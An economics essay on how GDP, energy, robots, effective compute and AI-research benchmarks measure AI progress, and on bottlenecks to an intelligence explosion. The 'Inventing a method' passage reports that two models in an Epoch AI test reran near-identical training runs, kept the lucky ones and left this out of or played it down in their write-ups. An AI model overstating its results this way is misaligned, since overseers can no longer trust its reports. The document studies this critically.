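Even with perfect data on every sale, measured growth would depend on which prices statisticians use to combine quantities into one number. Wentworth's post, *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, gives the example of an economy that makes three units of apples and three of brass, each at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output has tripled from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has risen only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. BEA's Fisher method would give growth of 102%.

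Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, although by his rough guess the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion. The transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices, but all the transistors in the world in 1960 were worth almost nothing at recent prices. He used to think that GDP's smooth history was strong evidence for a smooth AI takeoff, and now thinks it is almost no evidence, because after a huge jump in AI, GDP would mostly reflect whatever had not become cheap.

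The post overstates this somewhat, because it mostly describes an index with fixed recent prices. As commenters pointed out, nearly all rich countries now chain their figures, so a boom in a good is weighted by that good's share of spending at the time. But chaining only delays the loss of weight, since brass still falls from half of spending to a third.

Another commenter argued that goods should lose weight in GDP as they become cheaper. If people still valued a cheap good highly at the margin, they would buy much more of it, and it would keep its share of spending. For example, 2058 vintage wine can't be made before 2058, so its cost will fall that year from infinity to a few dollars, but no one will think this has revolutionised the economy. The argument seems right for consumers, but the weights have little relevance to power, because a missile does just as much damage when missiles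 become cheap.

Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that the fault goes deeper than the choice of base year. Chained real GDP would work well as a measure of living standards if everyone had the same tastes and divided their budget in the same proportions however rich they became. Higher real GDP would then always mean that people were better off, and the order in which improvements arrived wouldn't matter. But rich people spend a smaller share of their money on basic calories than starving people do. Because these proportions change with wealth, real GDP depends on the path an economy has taken as well as on what it now produces.

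Trammell again imagines a valuable new good that slows GDP growth. An economy makes only food, and its food output grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows 1% a year. If quartets take nearly all spending for the next fifty years, real GDP rises about 1.6-fold, compared with 11.5-fold in an otherwise identical economy without quartets. If the quartets then vanished, the two economies would produce the same things, but the one that had quartets would have a far lower real GDP.

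A government that banned string quartets at the start would therefore have had faster growth but unhappier people. Trammell thinks the same could happen in an automated economy where spending had shifted to things in fixed supply, such as natural beaches and the human touch. Banning their sale would make GDP growth explosive.

Anyone can now open unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so production of that book is in effect infinite. Readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell builds a model in which every product eventually becomes free and unlimited in this way, yet real GDP grows at a constant rate because spending always moves on to the next product.

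GDP has a good reputation because life has usually been better in richer countries and in periods with higher GDP. Those comparisons are between countries, or between dates in one history, but someone forecasting AI has to compare possible futures. Trammell argues that GDP is only weakly related to prosperity across those futures. He allows that GDP growth might be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's attention follows their spending.

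He thinks there is about a 50% chance that growth never rises much above ten times its present rate. If AI automates everything, his middle range for peak growth is ten to a trillion times today's rate. Very fast growth would still be strong evidence that AI had changed production, since it is hard to see what else could cause it, but normal growth is much weaker evidence that production hasn't changed.

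### Other measures

One candidate is real interest rates in bond markets, meaning rates after inflation. Fortune reports the economist Basil Halperin's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates, so growth of 10% would mean real rates near 10%. Like share prices, real rates could move years before GDP. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, but Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres. Any Baumol cap would also limit real rates, because investors who expected powerful AI but slow GDP growth would have no reason to demand higher rates.

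Energy use avoids the problem of prices because it is measured in physical units. It would eventually reveal an industrial explosion that GDP concealed, and Trammell suggests it for tracking how fast civilisation is using up the resources of the universe. But the world uses primary energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and it would take thousands of one-gigawatt data centres to raise that by 30%. An AI that took control by persuasion would need only a few such data centres. Energy use would also be a late sign of an industrial explosion. In Binder's model of the transition, the output of machinery doubles within months, while energy output takes four to five years to double.

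Counting robots measures automated industry more directly. If each robot can build A robots a year and spends a share s of its work on building more, their number grows at the rate sA. For example, if each robot could build two a year and spent half its time doing so, the number of robots would double every year. But a simple count treats a warehouse trolley as equal to a machine that can repair a turbine, so somebody has to weight the robots by what they can do, which brings back the index problem. The count also leaves out AI without a body.

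In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson prefers to measure what AI could do. He separates how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact grows, and measures the first mainly by the time from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. A task counts as automated once organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. His best guess for this period is three years, with an 80% chance that it is between about four months and 20 years.

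Because the measure ignores actual adoption, delays and hoarding don't distort it, but outsiders would find it hard to check. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson acknowledges that the share of tasks AI can perform will be difficult to measure, that the economy keeps adding new tasks, and that the answer depends on how much the AI costs to run. He calls the starting point of 20% fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach a starting point of 5%, and AI might already have transformed the world by the time it reached 50%. Weighting tasks by their 2020 economic value also gives little weight to skills that few people are paid for but that matter a great deal in a war or a coup.

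The pace of AI research may give the earliest warning, since faster research would come before most of the capabilities it produced. Only the laboratories can observe it well, and they have reasons to exaggerate it to investors and hide it from rivals. Counting experiments or lines of code would also be misleading if the extra work led to few discoveries.

Effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, is easier to estimate from outside because chips and power stations are hard to hide. Davidson thinks that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them, but he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The measure leaves out the quality of training data, and a total for the whole world doesn't show who controls the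 computers. It is also only loosely connected to danger. Davidson's model can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to GDP, but he says it can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception.

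## What the history of computing shows

Computing power grew extremely fast for decades while the economy grew at its usual pace. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compares the speed of more than 250 devices, from adding machines to personal computers, with calculation by hand. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

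From 1850 to 2006, computing speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7 trillion relative to other prices and by 73 trillion relative to wages. The table gives the median device of each period.

| Period | Speed (by hand = 1) | Calculation that an hour's wages would buy (by hand = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–39 | 18 | 9 |
| 1940s | 1,700 | 88 |
| 1950s | 120,000 | 3,900 |
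| 1960s | 2.9 million | 100,000 |
| 1970s | 75 million | 7 million |
| 1980s | 150 million | 8.5 million |
| 1990s | 40 billion | 190 billion |
| 2000–06 | 840 billion | 34 trillion |

Until the 1940s, calculation improved by about 3% a year, no faster than the rest of the economy. As late as 1946, at a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. Nordhaus used statistical tests to date the break to about 1944. From then on, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 18 months on average. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that costs kept falling rapidly after Nordhaus's data end, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

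In a passage quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones writes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Computing power therefore grew more than 40% a year for half a century. American income per person stayed on its 2% growth trend, and nobody could have detected the growth in computing power from the growth rate of GDP.

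Nordhaus gives two reasons why the gains to the economy were so much smaller than the gains in computing. As calculations got cheaper, people used them for less valuable purposes. Computers were also a tiny part of the economy's capital for most of the century. Together with software and office equipment, they made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. By his approximation, a given rate of improvement in computers added more than 20 times as much to economic welfare in 2000 as it had in 1945.

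### The share of income that goes to computers

Jones and Tonetti track the share of American income that goes to the owners of information technology. In private business, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

*A.I. & Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) shows this chart with lower numbers, on a scale from 2% to 3.2%, because it gives the share of GDP rather than of private business output. GDP also includes government, non-profit organisations and the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Private business produces about three-quarters of GDP, so 4.3% of its output is about 3.2% of GDP, and 3.0% is a little over 2.2%. In the slides for Jones's May 2026 talk, the chart's heading refers to GDP, but its axis gives the share of value added. Both versions show the decline since 2000.

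Computers' share of income has fallen surprisingly little, though Jones and Tonetti take the decline as evidence of weak links. Suppose computing became 100 times cheaper relative to everything else between 2000 and 2025. That is a fall of about 17% a year, much slower than Nordhaus found for earlier decades. If the elasticity were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and computers had kept doing the same tasks, the share would have dropped from 4.3% to less than 0.2%. A share of 3.0% implies an elasticity of about 0.9.

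The two figures are compatible if people kept finding new tasks for computers, as Jones and Tonetti's model would predict. Spreadsheets and payroll got cheaper and mattered less, while phones, online shops and data centres took their place. The 0.9 figure may be more useful for forecasting AI's share of the economy because it includes these new uses. It is close enough to 1 that slightly faster automation could have made computers' share rise.

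### Why both sides cite computing

Computing is the best precedent for the view that bottlenecks limit AI. Computing power, an essential input to nearly every industry, became millions of times more abundant, yet economic growth stayed near 2%. Jones illustrates why with matrices, the grids of numbers used throughout science and engineering. Computers invert them almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He also suggests that inventions such as semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI might only keep it at 2% for a while longer.

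The other side can point out that slow GDP growth did not slow computing. By Nordhaus's rough estimate, the United States had a thousandth of a unit of computing power per hour worked in 1900, about one unit at mid-century and about a trillion in 2005. Codebreaking, missile guidance and financial trading came to depend on computers during these same decades of ordinary GDP growth.

Armed forces used computers decades before computers had a noticeable effect on GDP, so a forecaster who waited for that effect before considering their military uses would have been decades late. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. ENIAC's first large job, in late 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Nordhaus reports that computers and office equipment made up 0.1% of the capital stock at the time, and most of that must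 have been typewriters and adding machines.

However, fast computers did not give the United States a lasting monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had far fewer computers but tested a bomb of similar design in 1955, three years after the Americans. Building the bomb also required reactors, uranium and a large industrial workforce, which calculation could not replace.

The history of computing is therefore strong evidence that a cap on GDP growth need not cap the growth of a strategic input. It is weaker evidence about how much power the extra input provides, and both sides tend to overstate what it shows. Computers could have changed a great deal outside the economy while GDP grew 2% a year, but a trillion-fold increase in calculation doesn't mean that they changed war or politics by anything like that factor.

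### Measuring AI's output

Korinek and McKelvey have made the most detailed attempt to produce similar figures for AI. They start from projections of how much electricity American AI data centres use, calculate how many hours the chips ran from the power each type draws, and multiply those hours by the lowest price for renting such a chip. "Spending" here therefore means what the computing would have cost to rent, not what companies invested in data centres. They measure physical capacity in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

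| Year | Spending on AI computing | Physical capacity (H100 equivalents) | Growth in capacity | Growth in quality-adjusted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million | 212% | 2,290% |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million | 214% | 2,271% |

As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales. In that estimate, spending grew even faster, by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

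The last column depends on two deflators. One is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do work. Korinek and McKelvey took prices from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. They sorted models into tiers by performance and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each tier from month to month. After they adjusted for longer answers, a dollar bought about 16 times as much inference each year as the year before. Spending on inference grew 2.4-fold in 2025, so inference output rose about 39-fold.

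The other deflator is for training and research. Earlier work found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year, so each unit of computing does nearly three times as much as it did a year earlier. Physical capacity grew 3.1-fold, so training output rose about ninefold.

Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their computing between the two. Korinek and McKelvey assumed an even split, based on anecdotal accounts. Averaging 39 and 9 gives a roughly 24-fold rise, which is the source of the 2,271% figure. If inference had taken only a fifth of the computing in both years, the rise would have been about 15-fold, and if it had taken four-fifths, about 33-fold. Using a Fisher index with an even split would give about 18-fold. The rise is enormous in every case, so the main finding doesn't depend on guessing the split correctly.

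It is more vulnerable to a wrong deflator. The link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and Korinek and McKelvey also have to assume that AI companies' profit margins on inference stayed about the same, since a price cut that came out of profits would look like a gain in efficiency. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) chose not to publish a series of AI prices in their US Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Posted prices may differ from what large customers pay, and a better model can cost more per word but need fewer words to finish a task.

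Statisticians had similar trouble with computers. Nordhaus found that the price of computing power fell about 40% a year from 1969 to 2005, while the official price index for computers fell roughly 20% a year. Part of the gap arose because the price of a computer covers more than its processor. In 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor, and the prices of the case, drives and assembly were not falling nearly as fast.

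### An AI economy on an island

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure called AI GDP. They imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. In 2025, the island sold services worth $164 billion and produced $110 billion of model training, which counts as investment. Subtracting $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labour gives an AI GDP of about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines.

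Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew about 2,600% a year. At 2023 prices, the island's 2025 output would be worth $31 trillion, roughly as much as the American economy produced, although nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. The island resembles a country whose exports multiply while their price collapses. Economists call this immiserizing growth if the country ends up poorer. AI companies' revenues rose, but by far less than their output.

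### What AI would add to GDP

Suppose all this computing were final output, its quality-adjusted quantity rose 23.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, and nothing else in a $30 trillion economy changed. The effect on GDP growth would depend on the index used to calculate it.

| Index | Effect on real GDP growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2024 prices | 6.8 percentage points |
| 2025 prices | 0.7 points |
| Fisher index, comparing the two years directly | 3.7 points |
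| Fisher index, chained month by month | 1.5 points |

Between 2024 and 2025, AI output rises from $90 billion to $2.1 trillion at 2024 prices, but only from $9 billion to $219 billion at 2025 prices. The Fisher result lies between the two, close to Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound of 4 points.

The monthly figure assumes that AI grew steadily through the year. In an ordinary industry, monthly and yearly chaining would give almost the same result. Here they differ by more than 2 points because prices and quantities changed so much within the year. The monthly figure probably measures buyers' gains better, since its weights change with their spending. If the deflator had recorded no fall in prices, AI would have added 0.4 points.

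Most of this would never be counted in GDP, because most AI output is an intermediate input. Suppose an insurer starts paying $1 million a year for AI that checks claims and keeps its prices the same. The AI company's sales rise by $1 million, but the insurer's value added falls by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change. GDP rises only if the insurer sells more or better insurance, or if the staff it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Inference, which businesses buy in this way, accounts for more than four-fifths of the 6.8 points. The ninefold rise in training output would also add little to GDP, since BEA values in-house models at cost.

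Soto and colleagues note that AI's contribution may be spread across all the industries that use it. They compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI and found fairly steady productivity trends in all three groups. The gains measured in experiments on individual tasks had not yet visibly changed those trends.

Korinek and McKelvey doubt that GDP will keep leaving out so much of the growth from computing. Better chips and free websites were useful only as far as people had time to use them, which limited how much growth GDP could leave out. AI may replace some of those people. Its price would then depend on the wages it competes with and might stop falling, so growth that GDP had left out could appear in it quite suddenly. That would require AI to do most of what workers do, and the data for 2024 and 2025 can't show how close it is to doing so.

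### Output and usable power

A 20-fold rise in quality-adjusted output means that AI could do about 20 times as much of the work it could already do. For some purposes, that is close to a 20-fold rise in power. An intelligence agency that could translate only one intercepted call in 20 could now translate them all. Further growth would then be of little use to it for translation. Conversable Economist makes this point about ordinary users, who may benefit less and less from extra speed and capability. Also, 20 copies of a mediocre military adviser would not be as useful as one good adviser.

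The figure could also be too low. Korinek and McKelvey's price index includes a new tier of performance only from the month after it appears, so it leaves out the gain when AI first does something no model could do at any price. Nordhaus faced the same difficulty, since modern computers perform tasks that would have been infeasible a century ago. This may be the most important omission for strategic power, because the first model able to break into a well-defended network could matter more than a large fall in the price of models that can't.

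Benchmarks can give different results even for simpler machines. Nordhaus compared two standard tests on the same 30 personal computers and found that performance per dollar improved 24% a year on one and 38% on the other. Neither test weighted its tasks by economic or military importance.

How the computing is organised also matters. In 2002, IBM listed a supercomputer at $50 million, about 34 times the price of personal computers with the same total arithmetic speed two years later. Some buyers paid such prices because separate computers could not run one very large simulation. Similarly, cheap AI spread across millions of users may give no one the abilities of a single laboratory with a million chips.

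Power also depends on what rivals have. Anyone can buy the cheaper models on a public marketplace, so a 16-fold fall in their price doesn't by itself give one country an advantage over another. Physical capacity is a better guide to relative strength, because a rival can't use chips it doesn't control. By that measure, American AI grew about threefold a year, far less than 20-fold but far faster than any economy.

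## Whether AI research has bottlenecks of its own

AI companies can use their growing stock of chips to develop better AI as well as to serve customers. If AI took over most of that research, slow productivity growth in restaurants and hospitals would do little to slow it, because a laboratory's experiments don't depend on them. But AI that writes code a thousand times faster than an engineer may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, for a chip to become free, or for a person to work out what a result means. The mathematics behind the Baumol cap would then apply to the research itself, and these slow steps would limit its overall pace.

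### A ceiling on research capacity

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the idea of weak links to AI research. A company has a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed number of chips on which it runs AI researchers. Research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability, written α, is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing. However many AI researchers the company runs,

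research capacity ≤ L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The same formula gave the larger gains for an arms industry that could spend its savings on whatever was still scarce. In a laboratory, the people whose tasks AI takes over move to the tasks it can't do.

The table gives research capacity at Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61. Human researchers working alone would score 1.

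| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour is 10 times human labour | AI labour is 1,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

A hundredfold increase in AI labour achieves very little if AI can do only half the tasks. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% achieves nothing if AI labour is only ten times human labour, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

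Ideas also get harder to find, so capacity has to keep growing just to keep progress steady. Tadepalli asks when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the company added no chips or people, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. Two ratios both have to exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

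If efficiency improves too slowly, the AI workforce is too small to keep up as research gets harder. If capability improves too slowly, AI gets very good at the tasks it can already do, but research moves only as fast as people can do the rest.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. That puts the efficiency return at 1.07, which is barely enough. Korinek and McKelvey's figure, a 16-fold yearly gain in what a dollar buys, is much higher, partly because it includes better hardware, which Tadepalli's main source excludes. His sources' estimates of efficiency growth also vary widely, and the lowest is only 9% a year.

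The capability return has a wider margin, at 3.45. Nobody has published a full list of research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI automate 60% of the work people still do, and he attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to better software. Software progress alone would then automate more than two-thirds of the remaining research tasks every year, compared with Jones and Tonetti's figure of about 4% for the computer industry.

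That gap is a reason to be cautious about the estimate. The 60% comes from 96 test tasks that are tidier than real research, and if AI completes a task only half the time, someone still has to catch the failures. But the capability return has a large margin for error, since it would be about 1.9 even with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37% only efficiency fell short, and in 7% only capability did. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the data are noisy and mostly describe research by humans.

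The model includes the computing needed to run AI researchers but leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which may be the tighter limit. Published estimates of how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments range from not at all to quite easily. Tadepalli also assumes that people always keep some tasks, so the model can't describe fully automated research.

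AI research could affect the balance of power even if it doesn't accelerate forever. Suppose AI can do 90% of a laboratory's research tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as the human staff, so research capacity rises 11-fold. If progress increases only with the square root of capacity, because researchers duplicate one another's work, the laboratory still advances more than three times as fast at first. A rival that kept its old pace would fall more than two years further behind in the first year.

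### Feedback between technologies

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, place AI in a network of technologies, where progress in one field can speed up research in others. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, summarise the result as showing that growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback through the whole network.

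An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each 1% improvement in AI software supplies 80% of the extra research effort needed to make the next 1% improvement at the same pace. Software progress alone would then slow. Now suppose better software also speeds up chip design, so that chips improve half as fast as software, and each 1% improvement in chips supplies 50% of the extra effort software research needs. Chips then contribute another 25%, bringing the total to 105%, and progress accelerates.

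This makes an explosion easier to reach than Tadepalli's model implies, but it also weakens the claim that AI research is independent of the rest of the economy. Software can improve inside a data centre, but better chips have to be manufactured and installed before they help, so feedback through chips is slower and depends on many more companies.

### Work that can't happen all at once

Standard growth models assume that doubling the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible, because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

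Trammell proposes that useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can divide up and coordinate. If the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being studied, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

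Extra computing power can reduce waiting time up to a point. Suppose a project needs twelve month-long experiments, and each has three possible results that determine which experiment to run next. Running them one at a time takes a year. If the laboratory runs each experiment alongside all three of its possible successors, it can finish in six months with 24 experiments. To finish in one month, it would need to run 265,720 experiments at once, covering every possible sequence of results.

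AI researchers may also be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. He also points out that today's copies think too much alike, which could slow their research. A hundred copies of Einstein, for example, might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

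Making AI researchers better, rather than more numerous, could overcome some of these limits, because researchers who guess right more often need fewer rounds of experiments. Trammell accepts this and thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion. His argument is mainly a reason to distrust forecasts of when this will happen, because hardly anyone has measured how well AI research can run in parallel.

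### Skills that need practice outside the laboratory

Even very fast AI research might mostly produce AI that is good at AI research. Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the data to let them practise most things. Programmers have left millions of complete programs on the internet, while diplomats and generals have left mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

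Reed considers three ways around this. A company could find methods that learn more from less data, but that doesn't help where no data exist. It could simulate the task, but its researchers would have no way to check the simulation against reality. Reed notes that on one coding benchmark, project maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Finally, a company could build AI that learns on the job as people do, but Reed argues that nobody could tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test them on.

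The last reply seems the least convincing. A laboratory could test fast learning on thousands of unfamiliar games and programs, and the method that did best might work well enough elsewhere. Reed's argument also applies more to some of the skills that matter for power than to others. An AI can practise breaking into computers on copies of real software and find out at once whether it succeeded, but it can't practise winning an election that way.

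If Reed is right, AI's power will depend on how widely people use it, and a laboratory couldn't pull far ahead in secret. But that power still wouldn't depend on GDP growth, because a company can learn from millions of customers, or an army from a year of drone warfare, while GDP grows at its usual rate.

### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one kind of judgement that these models leave uncertain. Its eight AI research tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts, and the details were kept private so that no model could have seen them. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each run could last up to 120 hours and use one H100 chip for up to 40 of them. At least two experts attempted each task under the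 same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

The main measure compares how much computing the AI and the expert needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

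Each run used one chip and did one experiment at a time, so this efficiency saves time as well as computing power. This is some evidence that better judgement can ease the limits on parallel work. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the estimated probability that improving research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that frontier research, which uses far more chips, would improve at the same rate as small tasks with quick and reliable scores.

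Final scores give less reason to expect an explosion. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models reach a good result much sooner, but their best results have improved at about the same pace as before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and found none with a newly invented component. The experts' submissions contained none either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

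The results also show weaknesses in judging evidence. In the strongest human runs, participants first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Choosing the next experiment therefore no longer looks like a bottleneck where a clear score exists, but deciding what to measure and whether a small gain is real still does.

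TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, which is hard to grade because experts disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimated that other human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI that had a clear score but required a new idea. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. It compared their results with those of SDPO, a recent technique invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

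Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%. Most of the idea also seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention them in its write-up. If a laboratory can't trust such reports, people have to check them, and checking becomes one of the human tasks that hold back the rest of the research. Having ten times as many AI researchers would then mostly increase the amount of work waiting to be checked.

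Two newer models didn't match the SDPO paper's score, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got its best score with a partial version of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the remaining weak links include carrying out difficult ideas as well as having them. However, this is a single paper, and a model that failed to rediscover SDPO might have found some other method more easily.

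Other tests of invention gave mixed results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and none produced a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a blog post about a similar contest in image recognition, reports that Fable introduced new ideas, whereas earlier models mostly adjusted settings.

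Progress may not always need deep ideas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a piece of chip software over 15% faster than the best human version. Experts judged its strategy to be similar to that of the best human engineers, but better executed. Enough such improvements could speed up research considerably, though they may run out sooner than deeper ones.

### Answering an open question

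In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with no score to aim for. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of each of two unpublished papers and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

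The agents did all the engineering without human help. But the authors gave the papers overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research.

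More money or time would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their AI credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. However, R&D World reports that Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and could do nothing for the last 100 hours.

Opus 4.8 was also tested in TasteVal, where it was 84% as efficient as the experts. It chose experiments almost as well as they did when it had a score to improve, but did poor research when it had to decide what would count as an answer. This suggests that results like TasteVal's are weak evidence of how close AI is to running a whole project.

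The evidence is thin, because it comes from only two papers and the graders knew that AI had written the work. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Opus 5.5 might do better, but it isn't clear that a laboratory could remove these failures by running more copies of a model.

### Research that depends on physical tests

Weapons and industrial research have the same kinds of bottleneck, and physical tests make some of them worse. Suppose a missile takes five years to develop, with two years for design and three for a series of tests in which each depends on the last. If AI made design instantaneous, the programme would still take three years. If AI also chose tests as efficiently as Opus 5.5 chose experiments in TasteVal, the tests would take about 1.3 years. Nobody has shown that AI could do this for missile tests, which lack the quick, reliable scores that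 helped the models in TasteVal.

The rule that slow tasks limit the whole therefore carries over. Good judgement also remains valuable, and it is worth more when each test is slow and expensive. Tadepalli's efficiency estimates don't carry over, because they describe the resources AI needs to think, and reducing those doesn't make a metal part wear out sooner in a durability test. His fast rate of automation doesn't carry over either, because it comes from tasks that people do at a computer.

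Evidence from drug and materials research supports the same conclusion. The studies that Bazzichi and colleagues review suggest that AI can rank candidate molecules before costly tests. But they also suggest that it speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs and in firms with enough expertise to discard false leads. In the natural sciences, researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. This narrowing resembles the duplicated effort that Trammell expects from large numbers of similar AI researchers.

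Money can relieve some of these limits, since a government can build more test ranges and try many designs at once. Better simulators could replace some tests, though engineers would first need to check them against physical data. How much these measures help depends on the weapon. Small drones are cheap enough to test by the hundred, and an army at war learns within days which designs work, so drone research could speed up almost as much as software. A new submarine or jet engine needs years of construction and testing, and AI researchers would spend much of that time waiting.

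## Whether chips, power and money tie AI to the rest of the economy

AI laboratories can't run more experiments without more chips and electricity, and other industries have to supply both. AI computing grew far faster than GDP in 2025 and 2026, so slow sectors did not limit it to the economy's growth rate. But much of that growth came from AI taking a larger share of existing factories, electricity, builders and savings, and that share can't keep rising at the present rate for long.

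### The inputs of one data centre

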